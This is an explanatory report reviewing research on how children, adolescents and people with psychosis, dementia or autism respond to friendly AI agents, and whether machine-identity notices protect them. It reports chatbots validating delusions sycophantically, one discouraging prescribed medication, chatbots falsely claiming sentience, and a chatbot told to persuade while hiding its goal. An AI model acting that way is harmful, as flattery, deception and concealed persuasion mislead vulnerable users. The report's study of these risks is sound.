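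Three children might all correctly answer that a chatbot is a machine but behave differently if it recommended a purchase. A child who is only pretending the chatbot is a person might stop once real money was involved. One who responds to it out of habit might find it awkward to refuse. One who believes it thinks for itself might take its recommendation as a sincere opinion. These predictions are untested, but they show why it isn't enough to ask children whether they know what they are talking to.

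A small study by Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, shows that children's reactions can be mixed. Eight children aged 6 to 11 played with three Curio toys, Gabbo, Grem and Grok, in two sessions. They asked the toys their birthdays and favourite colours, and one girl hugged a toy when it named its favourite number. She wanted Gabbo to be able to call and was disappointed that it had no phone number.

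The same children also tested and insulted the toys. One asked an impossible sum and cheered when the toy could not answer. Another called a toy "evil" and, when it denied this, asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" The toys stayed friendly whatever the children did, and often apologised when insulted. Dangol and colleagues worry that this teaches children that unkindness has no consequences. The children belonged to a design group that regularly works with researchers, so they may have been more willing than most to criticise a product.

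Jayathilake and Ma also argue that the risks change with age. They sorted the findings by Jean Piaget's developmental stages (roughly ages two to seven, seven to eleven, and twelve and over). Romantic attachment to a chatbot appeared only in the oldest group. Children in the youngest group did not recognise a chatbot's standard disclaimers, such as "As an AI language model". Jayathilake and Ma infer that the youngest users are most inclined to see a chatbot as alive and least able to correct that impression.

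This fits what psychologists know about young children, but the review is weak evidence for it. Few of the studies included children under six, so some reactions may be unreported in that group only because nobody looked for them. The finding about romance comes from a single study. When a study covered several stages, Jayathilake and Ma counted its results under each one, which makes the ages harder to compare. Most of the 35 studies were short, so they mainly recorded first reactions. Only three were purely quantitative.

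### Ages 11 to 15: two answers to the same problem

Kim and colleagues tested how an agent's style affects young adolescents. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Each parent and child read two conversations, in random order, between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student felt hurt because classmates had ignored their ideas in a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to speak up.

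One chatbot used a relational style, speaking like a friend by expressing feelings in the first person, offering affirmation and promising to be there. It ended by saying, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other used a transparent style, offering help while stating that it was a machine without feelings. It said, for example, that AI "doesn't experience feelings" but that being ignored can upset students. The conversations were 175 and 179 words long.

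The table shows the adolescents' average ratings on five-point scales. The last column is comparable to Cohen's *d*.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
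| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The relational style had a fairly large effect on how close and human-like the chatbot seemed, but a much smaller one on trust. Kim and colleagues report significant differences for every rating except helpfulness, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and gender. In further checks that accounted for AI use and mental-health diagnoses, they list the differences in human-likeness, likeability and closeness as robust, but not the difference in trust.

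They conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. The raw ratings make this doubtful, since the gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust. A simple comparison of each adolescent's two ratings would probably have found it significant. Even if the people who rated one chatbot highest had all rated the other lowest, which gives the greatest possible uncertainty, the standard error with 276 adolescents would be about

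(1.04 + 1.14) / √276 ≈ 0.13

where 1.04 and 1.14 are the standard deviations of the two helpfulness ratings. The difference of 0.41 is about three times that, and twice is normally enough for statistical significance. The adjusted result therefore does not establish that the styles were equally helpful. Some adolescents may have trusted the relational chatbot more because they thought it gave better advice.

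Among adolescents, 67% preferred the friendlier, relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% said both were equally good. These figures exclude 31 adolescents who wanted neither or were unsure. Parents were more cautious when choosing for their child, with 53% preferring the relational chatbot and 29% the transparent one.

Kim and colleagues then compared the adolescents who preferred each style. The scores below use a scale on which 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Parents rated family relationships, and the adolescents rated their own stress and anxiety.

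| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Those who preferred the relational chatbot also had poorer relationships with their peers, but only compared with those who liked both chatbots equally. Differences in loneliness between the groups were too small to be reliable, and depression did not differ significantly. The result for stress weakened when the researchers accounted for AI use and diagnoses.

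This is better evidence about vulnerability than most surveys provide, because each adolescent compared two styles. A link between anxiety and preferring the relational style therefore cannot arise merely because anxious adolescents like every chatbot more, and it suggests that anxiety moderates how adolescents respond to the two styles. However, the relational style appealed to most adolescents, not just a troubled minority, and those who preferred it had an average anxiety score close to that of the whole sample. Much of the anxiety gap between the two groups came from the roughly 35 adolescents who chose the transparent style and were unusually calm.

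The experiment also does not show that adolescents respond more strongly than adults, because the parents were choosing for their children. Nor does it show that the relational style does any harm, because the adolescents read someone else's conversation and never used either chatbot. An anxious thirteen-year-old who prefers a warm reply might become dependent on the chatbot, or might feel encouraged to talk to her classmates. Poor relationships could lead adolescents to prefer relational chatbots, or using such chatbots could have made their relationships worse.

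Kim and colleagues also changed several things at once. The transparent chatbot denied having feelings, avoided "I" and cited research, so its lower scores could reflect a stiff tone rather than its honesty. A chatbot could say "I'm a program, so I can't feel hurt, but that sounds like a rotten day" and perhaps keep much of the warmth. Boys rated the relational chatbot higher than girls did on all five scales, with no such difference for the transparent one, so girls may not be more drawn to emotional language than boys.

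### Children as customers

None of those chatbots was used to sell anything. Suppose an AI fox in a children's game chats with players and says, "I love exploring with you! This hat would look amazing on you, and it's only £3." To judge the offer, a child has to recognise it as one, understand that the fox's words serve the company, and be willing to say no even if it feels like disappointing the fox.

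Children learn to recognise persuasion gradually. In a 1999 review of 25 years of research on children as consumers, Deborah Roedder John found that most can tell a television advertisement from a programme by about the age of five. By seven or eight, they usually understand that advertisements try to persuade them. But older children do not always use this knowledge unless they are reminded of it.

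Friendly characters make it harder for children to recognise selling. In an experiment published in 1988, Dale Kunkel found that young children were worse at telling a commercial from the cartoon around it when both featured the same characters. An AI character can play with a child and sell to her in the same conversation, without even a commercial break to separate the two. Children may therefore learn to recognise selling by conversational agents later than they learn to recognise television advertising.

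When one of the toys Dangol and colleagues studied answered a request by directing the children to its companion app, two of them called this "advertising". They had good reason to notice the promotion, because it interrupted what they were doing. A suggestion that fitted into a game might have been harder to recognise as advertising.

The researchers also gave the children unfinished comics to complete. In one, a toy forgets a child's friends and asks for a paid subscription to extend its memory. One girl had her character accept the explanation but haggle over the fee, asking, "would I really need to pay $4.99 a month?" She recognised the sale and doubted that the price was fair, but she treated the toy as the seller, able to lower a price that the company would set.

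A customer who has recognised a sales pitch also needs to be able to end the conversation. The toys normally stopped only when a child said "go to sleep". When one boy tried "go to bed" and other versions, his toy carried on, and he complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A sales agent with the same fault would keep presenting an offer to a child who had already tried to refuse it.

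None of the studies described here had an AI agent sell to children, so none measured whether a friendly agent sells more to them than a plain one. *If My Toy Could Talk* (October 2026) still describes research on how children interact with generative AI toys as limited. The closest evidence comes from the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, which were not designed to study children. Most adults who had been warned that the agent would promote certain books still chose one of those books. If adults often follow promotion they know about, children's growing knowledge may protect them less than parents hope.

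Knowing an agent's purpose can help people resist persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were less persuaded on a policy question if they learned beforehand that the chatbot intended to persuade them. They also argued back more and found the chatbot colder. Children need to understand what persuasion is for such a notice to work, so it is unlikely to help a five-year-old but might help a twelve-year-old.

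Children differ from adults in both how they respond and what they can lose. A parent often controls the bank card and can ask for a refund, which limits many financial losses, but parents cannot recover a secret in the same way. If a child tells a friendly agent about a family argument, a company may keep that information for years, and the child may be too young to understand what that means.

### The Character.AI cases

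The cases against the chatbot-character service Character.AI involve both emotional harm and the disclosure of private information. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes a wrongful-death lawsuit filed in 2024, which alleged that the service's chatbots drew a child into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the service's characters.

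The company settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide earlier in 2026, so those cases did not decide whether the allegations were true. Several states also investigated the company and identified what the Illinois Attorney General calls "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law. This is the states' assessment, not a court's finding.

The cases give regulators good reason to investigate, but they cannot establish how much the chatbots' personalities contributed. A romantic character may keep a distressed teenager talking, but a chatbot that fails to respond properly to suicidal messages may endanger him whatever its personality. The teenager's life outside the app may also have contributed. To separate these causes, investigators would need at least the full conversations and evidence about that life. The characters were also companions, so the cases provide little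 evidence about the effect of a friendly agent that books tickets.

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Oregon objected to the planned sale, which included users' conversations, arguing that a buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The sale concerned more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors.

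On 2 December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform, with an offer worth more than $32 million. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will keep the service running and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. If the company identifies minors by the age on their accounts, it would not exclude children who registered as adults.

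The sale needs a judge's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The company also faces private lawsuits and investigations by American states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bankruptcy shows that teenagers who confide in a chatbot character cannot know which company will later hold those conversations.

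## People with mental illness, cognitive impairment or autism

An AI booking agent with a warm personality could cause different problems for different guests. A guest in a manic episode might take its enthusiasm as confirmation of a false belief. A guest with dementia might forget what she has already bought, and an autistic guest might find the agent's hints hard to interpret. Evidence about one of these problems does not apply to the others, and most of the research so far concerns psychosis.

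### How an agreeable agent could strengthen a delusion

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which can include hallucinations and delusions. A delusion is a belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep, grand plans and reckless spending.

Suppose a guest who has slept two hours a night for a week notices that his room number matches his date of birth, and asks the hotel's agent whether this is a sign. If the agent replies, "The system picks room numbers at random," he has an ordinary explanation. A very agreeable agent might instead reply, "What a lovely coincidence, that room was clearly meant for you!" He now seems to have someone who agrees with him, so his next message is bolder. The agent bases its next reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier agreement. When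 it then offers him the penthouse suite, he may take the offer as another sign.

*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) suggests that an "amplification spiral" arises when a chatbot copies the user's language, builds its replies around the user's personal history and validates the user's ideas without testing them against reality. The chatbot can also continue indefinitely, whereas a friend would eventually object or need to sleep. People with psychosis tend to draw conclusions from little evidence and to see intentions behind events, which could speed up the process. The paper presents all this as a hypothesis.

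A mathematical model suggests that such a spiral does not even require faulty reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, which favours one of the claims by odds of 3 to 2. If she assumes that the chatbot picks its evidence impartially, and has seen *n* more pieces for the false claim than for the true one, then

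odds that the false claim is true = 1.5ⁿ

Twelve extra pieces of evidence give odds of about 130 to 1, which is more than 99% certainty. A sycophantic chatbot picks or invents evidence for whatever the user has just said, so a chance leaning early on reinforces itself. When the chatbot did this in every round, about half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped only partly.

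The simulated user had no relatives to talk to and no other source of facts, so the model shows only that this effect is possible, not how often it occurs. The model also leaves out warmth, so a curt chatbot that always agreed would have the same effect. This suggests that a hotel worried about delusions should first test how readily its agent agrees with guests. Friendliness may still matter indirectly, since the steering vector that made Kirk and colleagues' agent friendlier also made it more sycophantic.

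Real conversations are consistent with the hypothesis but cannot confirm it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs showed delusional thinking. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to express it. Moore and colleagues had no logs from heavy users who stayed well, so they could not tell which features distinguished the harmful conversations.

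Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people in what appears to be the same collection, so their results are not independent confirmation. They found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. The user had the stronger immediate influence on the chatbot, but the chatbot's influence on the user lasted longer. The largest cumulative influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages. This suggests that users tend to cause the sudden escalations and chatbots keep them going, but a worsening illness could produce the same sequence. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would settle the matter but would be unethical.

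### How strong is the evidence on psychosis?

The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) told him that he "might be a prototype for what's next" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice.

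The man also asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire. ChatGPT answered that he had "a billion-pound brain" and suggested ways to promote and brand his ideas, though it also told him not to leave his job without a plan. This is the closest the case comes to a transaction. Shah and Morrin do not report that this encouragement cost him money, though it could cost a person in a manic state a lot. They consider the drugs a likelier cause of the episode than the chatbot.

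Illness can also come before heavy AI use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis when his parents reported that he was growing more secretive. By then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Fourteen people had used the chatbot for administrative tasks. Chandra and colleagues mention a similar case, in which Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began by using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

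Everyone in Morrin and colleagues' sample had sought out a place to report harm, so the proportions do not apply to chatbot users in general. Financial loss was a common complaint, but it is unclear from the accounts whether anyone lost money by buying something from an agent.

Psychiatric records avoid some of this selection, because clinicians write them for other purposes. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the notes on 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients and judged that 38 might have come to harm, most often through delusions (11 patients). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to talk through problems. Another 20 used them for practical tasks, which the researchers thought were more likely to help than to harm.

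In Aarhus University's *New research*, researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard calls chatbots "risky" for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is sensible advice for clinicians, but the patient records cannot show how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot. They also do not give a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots.

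The largest numbers come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, these shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

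Some of the users flagged by the software may show no signs of psychosis, because even an accurate test produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. In an invented example, 500 of a million users show such signs. If the software detects 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 other users, it reports 700 people, or 0.07% of all users, and 43% of those reports are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem.

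Even a perfectly accurate count would not reveal how many cases chatbots cause. The effect of a chatbot is a difference:

effect = share of users with signs − share of the same people who would have had signs without the chatbot

OpenAI estimated only the share of users who show signs of psychosis each week. This doesn't show that chatbots cause psychosis, since any large group of people will include some with such signs. The low percentage doesn't show that chatbots are safe either, because they could have caused or worsened many of those cases.

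People at risk of psychosis seem to be more exposed. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used generative AI, 22% of people with high scores on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk used it several times a day, compared with about 10% of the others. The high scorers were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend or therapist. Participants were surveyed only once, so the study cannot show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first.

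None of these studies varied an agent's personality or observed a purchase. But comparisons show that replies to people in such states can differ between models. OpenAI reports that clinicians who rated replies in difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians did not assess what happened to the users.

### Depression and anxiety

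Trials have found that therapy chatbots can benefit people with depression or anxiety. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. Part of the difference may come from the attention and hope that any treatment provides, which people on a waiting list don't get. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports that two other purpose-built chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, may also reduce symptoms, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

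Chatbots designed for therapeutic purposes can still give bad advice. Buck and Maheux note that in 2023 Tessa, a chatbot provided by the US National Eating Disorders Association, encouraged weight-loss strategies.

Chatbots can also reinforce reassurance-seeking. For example, an anxious guest might ask a hotel's agent whether his booking is safe. If it replies "All confirmed, nothing to worry about!", he feels relieved, which makes him more likely to ask again when the doubt returns. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder usually try to break this cycle, because each answer keeps the person from learning that the doubt would fade by itself. The Danish records included a few patients whose chatbot use involved obsessions or compulsions.

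A receptionist would probably lose patience by the guest's fifth call, which is unpleasant but sets a limit. A warm agent would be just as kind on the fiftieth. However, "Confirmed" from a terse agent might relieve the guest's doubt equally well, in which case the problem is constant availability, not personality. Either agent could send one written confirmation and refer the guest to it if he asks again.

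How patients use a chatbot may matter more than whether they use one. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, Korean psychiatrists tended to describe limited use as helpful and linked heavy use and overreliance to worse symptoms. One psychiatrist had a patient who told ChatGPT to help organise their emotions rather than offer comfort, and whose symptoms improved. This single anecdote shows that a distressed person may prefer a less soothing manner.

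Depression might do more damage after a sale than during it. Someone with little energy may notice an unwanted £40 charge but not cancel it in time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more errors when users expressed sadness, which is a further reason for concern, although their users were simulated. The therapy trial compared a chatbot with no treatment, so it offers no evidence about how warm agents compare with plain ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adolescents did compare two styles, and those who preferred the friendlier one were more anxious, but they were not a group of patients and they bought nothing.

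### Dementia, intellectual disability and consent to a purchase

A notice that an agent is a machine helps only if the customer remembers this, or can work it out again, when she makes a decision. Suppose Joan, who has dementia, phones a hotel. The agent introduces itself as an automated assistant, and she understands. Ten minutes later she has forgotten, and the agent says in a friendly voice, "Lovely to have you back, Joan. Shall I add the cover, as usual?" She may believe she is talking to someone who knows her and would not sell her anything she didn't need. If she also forgets the purchase, she may phone the next day and buy the cover again.

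A customer with an intellectual disability may remember that a hotel's AI agent is a machine without understanding that its friendliness serves the hotel's interests. Some people with intellectual disabilities also tend to say yes to questions they have not understood, so "Shall I add the insurance for you?" is a poor test of what they want. "What will the insurance cost you?" is a better test because a yes does not answer it.

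In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and it does not treat an unwise choice as proof of incapacity. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Retaining the information briefly can be enough, so a person might make a valid purchase and have no memory of it two hours later.

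Capacity also varies with the decision and over time. Doctors judged that Shah and Morrin's patient could not consent to hospital admission. Some weeks later, other clinicians judged that he could refuse his medication, although his mood had still been abnormally high when he was admitted to their unit. A hotel would not be able to determine from a diagnosis on a customer's file whether she has the capacity to book a room today.

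Joan arguably does not need to know that the agent is a machine in order to consent to a simple booking. She needs to understand the room, the dates and the price, which are the same whoever the seller is. That changes if she accepts the cover because she thinks a friend is recommending it. Her mistake about the agent is then part of her reason for buying, and the agent's familiar manner has encouraged that mistake.

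English courts generally uphold a contract with someone who lacked mental capacity unless the other party knew this, or ought to have known it. A hotel receptionist who hears the same question four times may realise that something is wrong. If an AI agent answers instead, perhaps no employee reads the transcript, and it is harder to say what the hotel ought to have known. Companies could reduce the risk without diagnosing anyone, for example by having the software query duplicate purchases and by letting customers name a relative who receives a copy of each order.

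None of the research described here tested how people with dementia or intellectual disabilities respond to agents with different personalities, or observed people in these groups making a purchase. Satake and colleagues' review of companion agents covered only older people without cognitive impairment, so its mildly encouraging results do not apply to Joan. Thongbue Wongbandue's case involved impaired judgement, but not a purchase.

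### Autistic customers

Autism affects how people communicate and respond to change and sensory input, and autistic people differ greatly from one another. Some find text-based agents easier to deal with than staff. They don't have to read a face or answer quickly, and they can reread messages and ask the same question several times without annoying anyone.

In *"It's the only thing I can trust"* (2024), JiWoong Jang and colleagues had 11 autistic adults put questions about their social difficulties at work to a GPT-4 chatbot and to a human adviser whose identity the researchers had disguised. The participants strongly preferred the chatbot, but a coach who specialises in supporting autistic job-seekers was concerned that some of its advice was questionable. Users can therefore prefer a chatbot even if its advice is unreliable, although the study was too small to show how common either reaction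 is.

Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) suggests that companion apps give autistic people a safe place to practise conversation. This is the opinion of two commentators, and it concerns companion apps rather than agents used in everyday transactions. Practising with an agent that is always agreeable might also prepare autistic people poorly for conversations with less agreeable people.

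Reports of harm are no more conclusive. In Morrin and colleagues' collection, 23 of the 185 accounts mentioned a neurodevelopmental diagnosis, but the published figures do not separate autism from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

An agent's agreeable manner could mislead autistic customers who take language literally. Rahman and Desai's style instructions for an agreeable agent call for softened suggestions and words such as "might". Such a customer could read "You might like to bring some ID" as optional, and then find that the hotel won't check him in without it. "Bring photo ID" avoids the problem. A promise such as "I'm always here for you" could mislead the same customer.

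Jang and colleagues compared a chatbot with a person, not two chatbot personalities, and their participants were seeking advice instead of booking a hotel room. Whether autistic customers understand a plain agent better than a chatty one, or spend less with it, remains untested. Meanwhile, a hotel could let every guest choose between a chatty and a plain agent and keep that setting through software updates, so nobody would have to disclose a diagnosis to get clear answers.

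## Whether telling users that the agent is a machine protects them

Lawmakers have mostly left agents' personalities alone and instead required companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the reasoning behind the European Union's rule. People who know that they are dealing with AI can make informed decisions, avoid relying on it too heavily and calibrate their trust. But a notice protects a customer only if three premises hold:

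1. The harm rests on a false belief that the agent is human.
2. The notice corrects the belief.
3. The corrected belief changes what the customer does.

Suppose Daniel, the recently widowed guest, buys £40 cancellation cover after a hotel's agent sends him a kind message about his loss. A notice that the agent is a machine might have made him pause if he thought a receptionist had written the message, but he would have learned nothing new from the notice if he already knew the message came from software and was moved by it anyway.

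### Customers who think they are talking to a person

The best-known evidence that a notice can change behaviour comes from telephone sales. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. If an undisclosed chatbot sold to 20 customers in every hundred, a disclosed one would sell to about four:

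20 × (1 − 0.797) ≈ 4

Most people who received an undisclosed call presumably thought the caller was a person, so a notice would have corrected a false belief. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, had shorter calls and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

However, the drop in purchases does not necessarily mean that customers made better decisions. Luo and colleagues attribute it to prejudice against machines, because the chatbot was objectively competent, so some customers may have turned down a product that would have suited them. The researchers also found that the drop was smaller when the chatbot disclosed later in the call or when customers had more experience of AI. Late disclosure helps the seller but leaves customers uninformed while the agent is persuading them. The effect of experience suggests that the drop would be smaller today, when far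 more people have used AI.

### Customers who already know

In July 2026, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy issue in a typed chat with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that goal. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that all participants talked to the same chatbot and were randomly assigned the notice they saw.

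| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made practically no difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Afterwards, 97.8% of people remembered the label. But 98–99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot, so correcting the false belief that the agent was human could protect at most about 2% of them.

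This supports the main objection to identity notices, Nass's point that people respond socially to software even when they know what it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite a 2025 study in which an AI was similarly persuasive whether people believed it was an AI or a human. A related argument on Oxford's Uehiro blog is that even carefully designed interventions may not override people's deep tendency to see chatbots as human-like.

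The objection is weaker for some customers. The experiment used political arguments in a typed chat, and its participants were adults who take online surveys. A phone agent with a human-sounding voice would probably be mistaken for a person more often, as would any agent that talks to customers with dementia. The notice may not correct these customers' belief, just as the AI label on "Big sis Billie" apparently did not correct Thongbue Wongbandue's.

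The fuller notice quoted the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to conceal its goal. The experiment cannot show which of these details mattered. The notice cut the shift in opinion by only half, and most readers in the e-book experiments likewise still chose a promoted book despite a warning and a "Sponsored" label.

Participants who read the fuller notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so companies have little reason to provide such a notice voluntarily. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could write a misleading one.

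Learning about an agent's methods may also change people's opinion of it more than their willingness to rely on it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes an agent's manipulative tactics. The interface reduced participants' belief in the agent's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intended reliance on its advice by only 0.52. When the researchers later told everyone about the agent's true incentive, participants who had not used the interface still rated the agent's advice more highly than those who had. Telling users about an agent's incentive after a sale may therefore not undo its influence.

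### Four facts a notice could disclose

An agent could tell users that it is a machine, that it has no feelings, that it is trying to sell something, or whom it works for. A user can know any one of these without knowing the others. The wordings below are invented.

| Fact | Possible wording | Risk it addresses | Whom it may not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a machine | "I'm an automated system, not a person." | Impersonation, including romance scams | People who respond socially to software they know is software |
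| It has no feelings | "I can't worry about you or miss you." | Attachment to apparent affection, and guilt about refusing an offer | People who value the attention anyway |
| Whom it works for | "I work for the hotel." | Mistaking a seller's agent for an impartial adviser | People who don't consider what the hotel wants |
| It is trying to sell | "The hotel has told me to offer cover to every guest." | Selective praise, omissions and well-timed offers | People who recognise the pitch but buy anyway |

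Users cannot tell whether an agent is selling something just from knowing whom it works for. A hotel's agent that only reschedules bookings has nothing to sell, while the maker of a guest's own travel assistant might earn commission from certain hotels.

For Daniel's purchase, the disclosure about selling would probably be the most useful, because he might mistake a sales message for concern. If he learned that every guest gets the same offer, he would know that it has nothing to do with his grief. None of the experiments described here compared all four disclosures, so the table shows which risks they could address in principle.

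### Less human wording and repeated reminders

An agent can also tell users in its own replies that it is a machine. In a US sample, *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people liked a chatbot less when it did this, and had less cognitive trust in it, meaning confidence in its ability. The paper did not report a fall in affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. If these results hold generally, such statements could make customers doubt correct answers without making them less attached to the agent.

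Other results are mixed. Kim and colleagues found that adolescents felt less close to a chatbot with a transparent style, but Cohn and colleagues found that replacing "I" with "the system" made no difference to trust. Removing false intimacy may be more promising than adding disclaimers. In *CompanionSim*, a chatbot's claims about its relationship with the user lowered its ratings for likeability, human-likeness and both kinds of trust, so a company might lose nothing by dropping such claims.

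Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, describes a New York law under which companion chatbots must repeat a notice every three hours or sooner. The notice tells users that the chatbot is not a person and "is unable to feel human emotion".

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that reminding users they are talking to a machine may fail to help or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. The researchers note that people in relationships with chatbots already know the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment. An isolated person may also feel lonelier after being reminded that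 their one source of support is not a person.

The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who longs to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite the final message of one young person who expressed that wish, though the message does not show that a reminder contributed to the death.

An opinion article in Undark (2025) takes the opposite view and calls for frequent reminders instead of one-time disclosures, along with referral to human support when a user seems at risk. Supporters can argue that people lose sight of facts they knew at the start during hours of conversation. A customer with dementia may forget a disclosure within minutes. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, chatbots often claimed to be sentient, and a reminder would at least contradict those claims.

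The claim that reminders encourage confiding is the weakest part of the case against them. Users who already know that a chatbot isn't human learn nothing new from a reminder, so it gives them no reason to confide more. The worry about distress is harder to answer, because being reminded of a known fact can still hurt. Both sides rely on inference, since none of the studies described here tested repeated reminders in a trial.

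The risk probably depends on the conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm when the topic is less emotional. "You are talking to an automated system" is unlikely to upset someone comparing insurance prices. However, a reminder set to appear every three hours will appear whether the user is choosing a hotel or talking about a death.

### The rules in December 2026

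The main rules differ in whether they apply to everyday transactions or only to companions.

| Rule | Who must comply | Required notice | Does it reach shopping and service agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | That the person is interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Yes |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would think otherwise; extra notices for known minors | Not if the bot is only for customer service |
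| Maine, Title 10, §1500-DD | Anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers | That the consumer is not dealing with a human, if a reasonable consumer might think otherwise | Yes |
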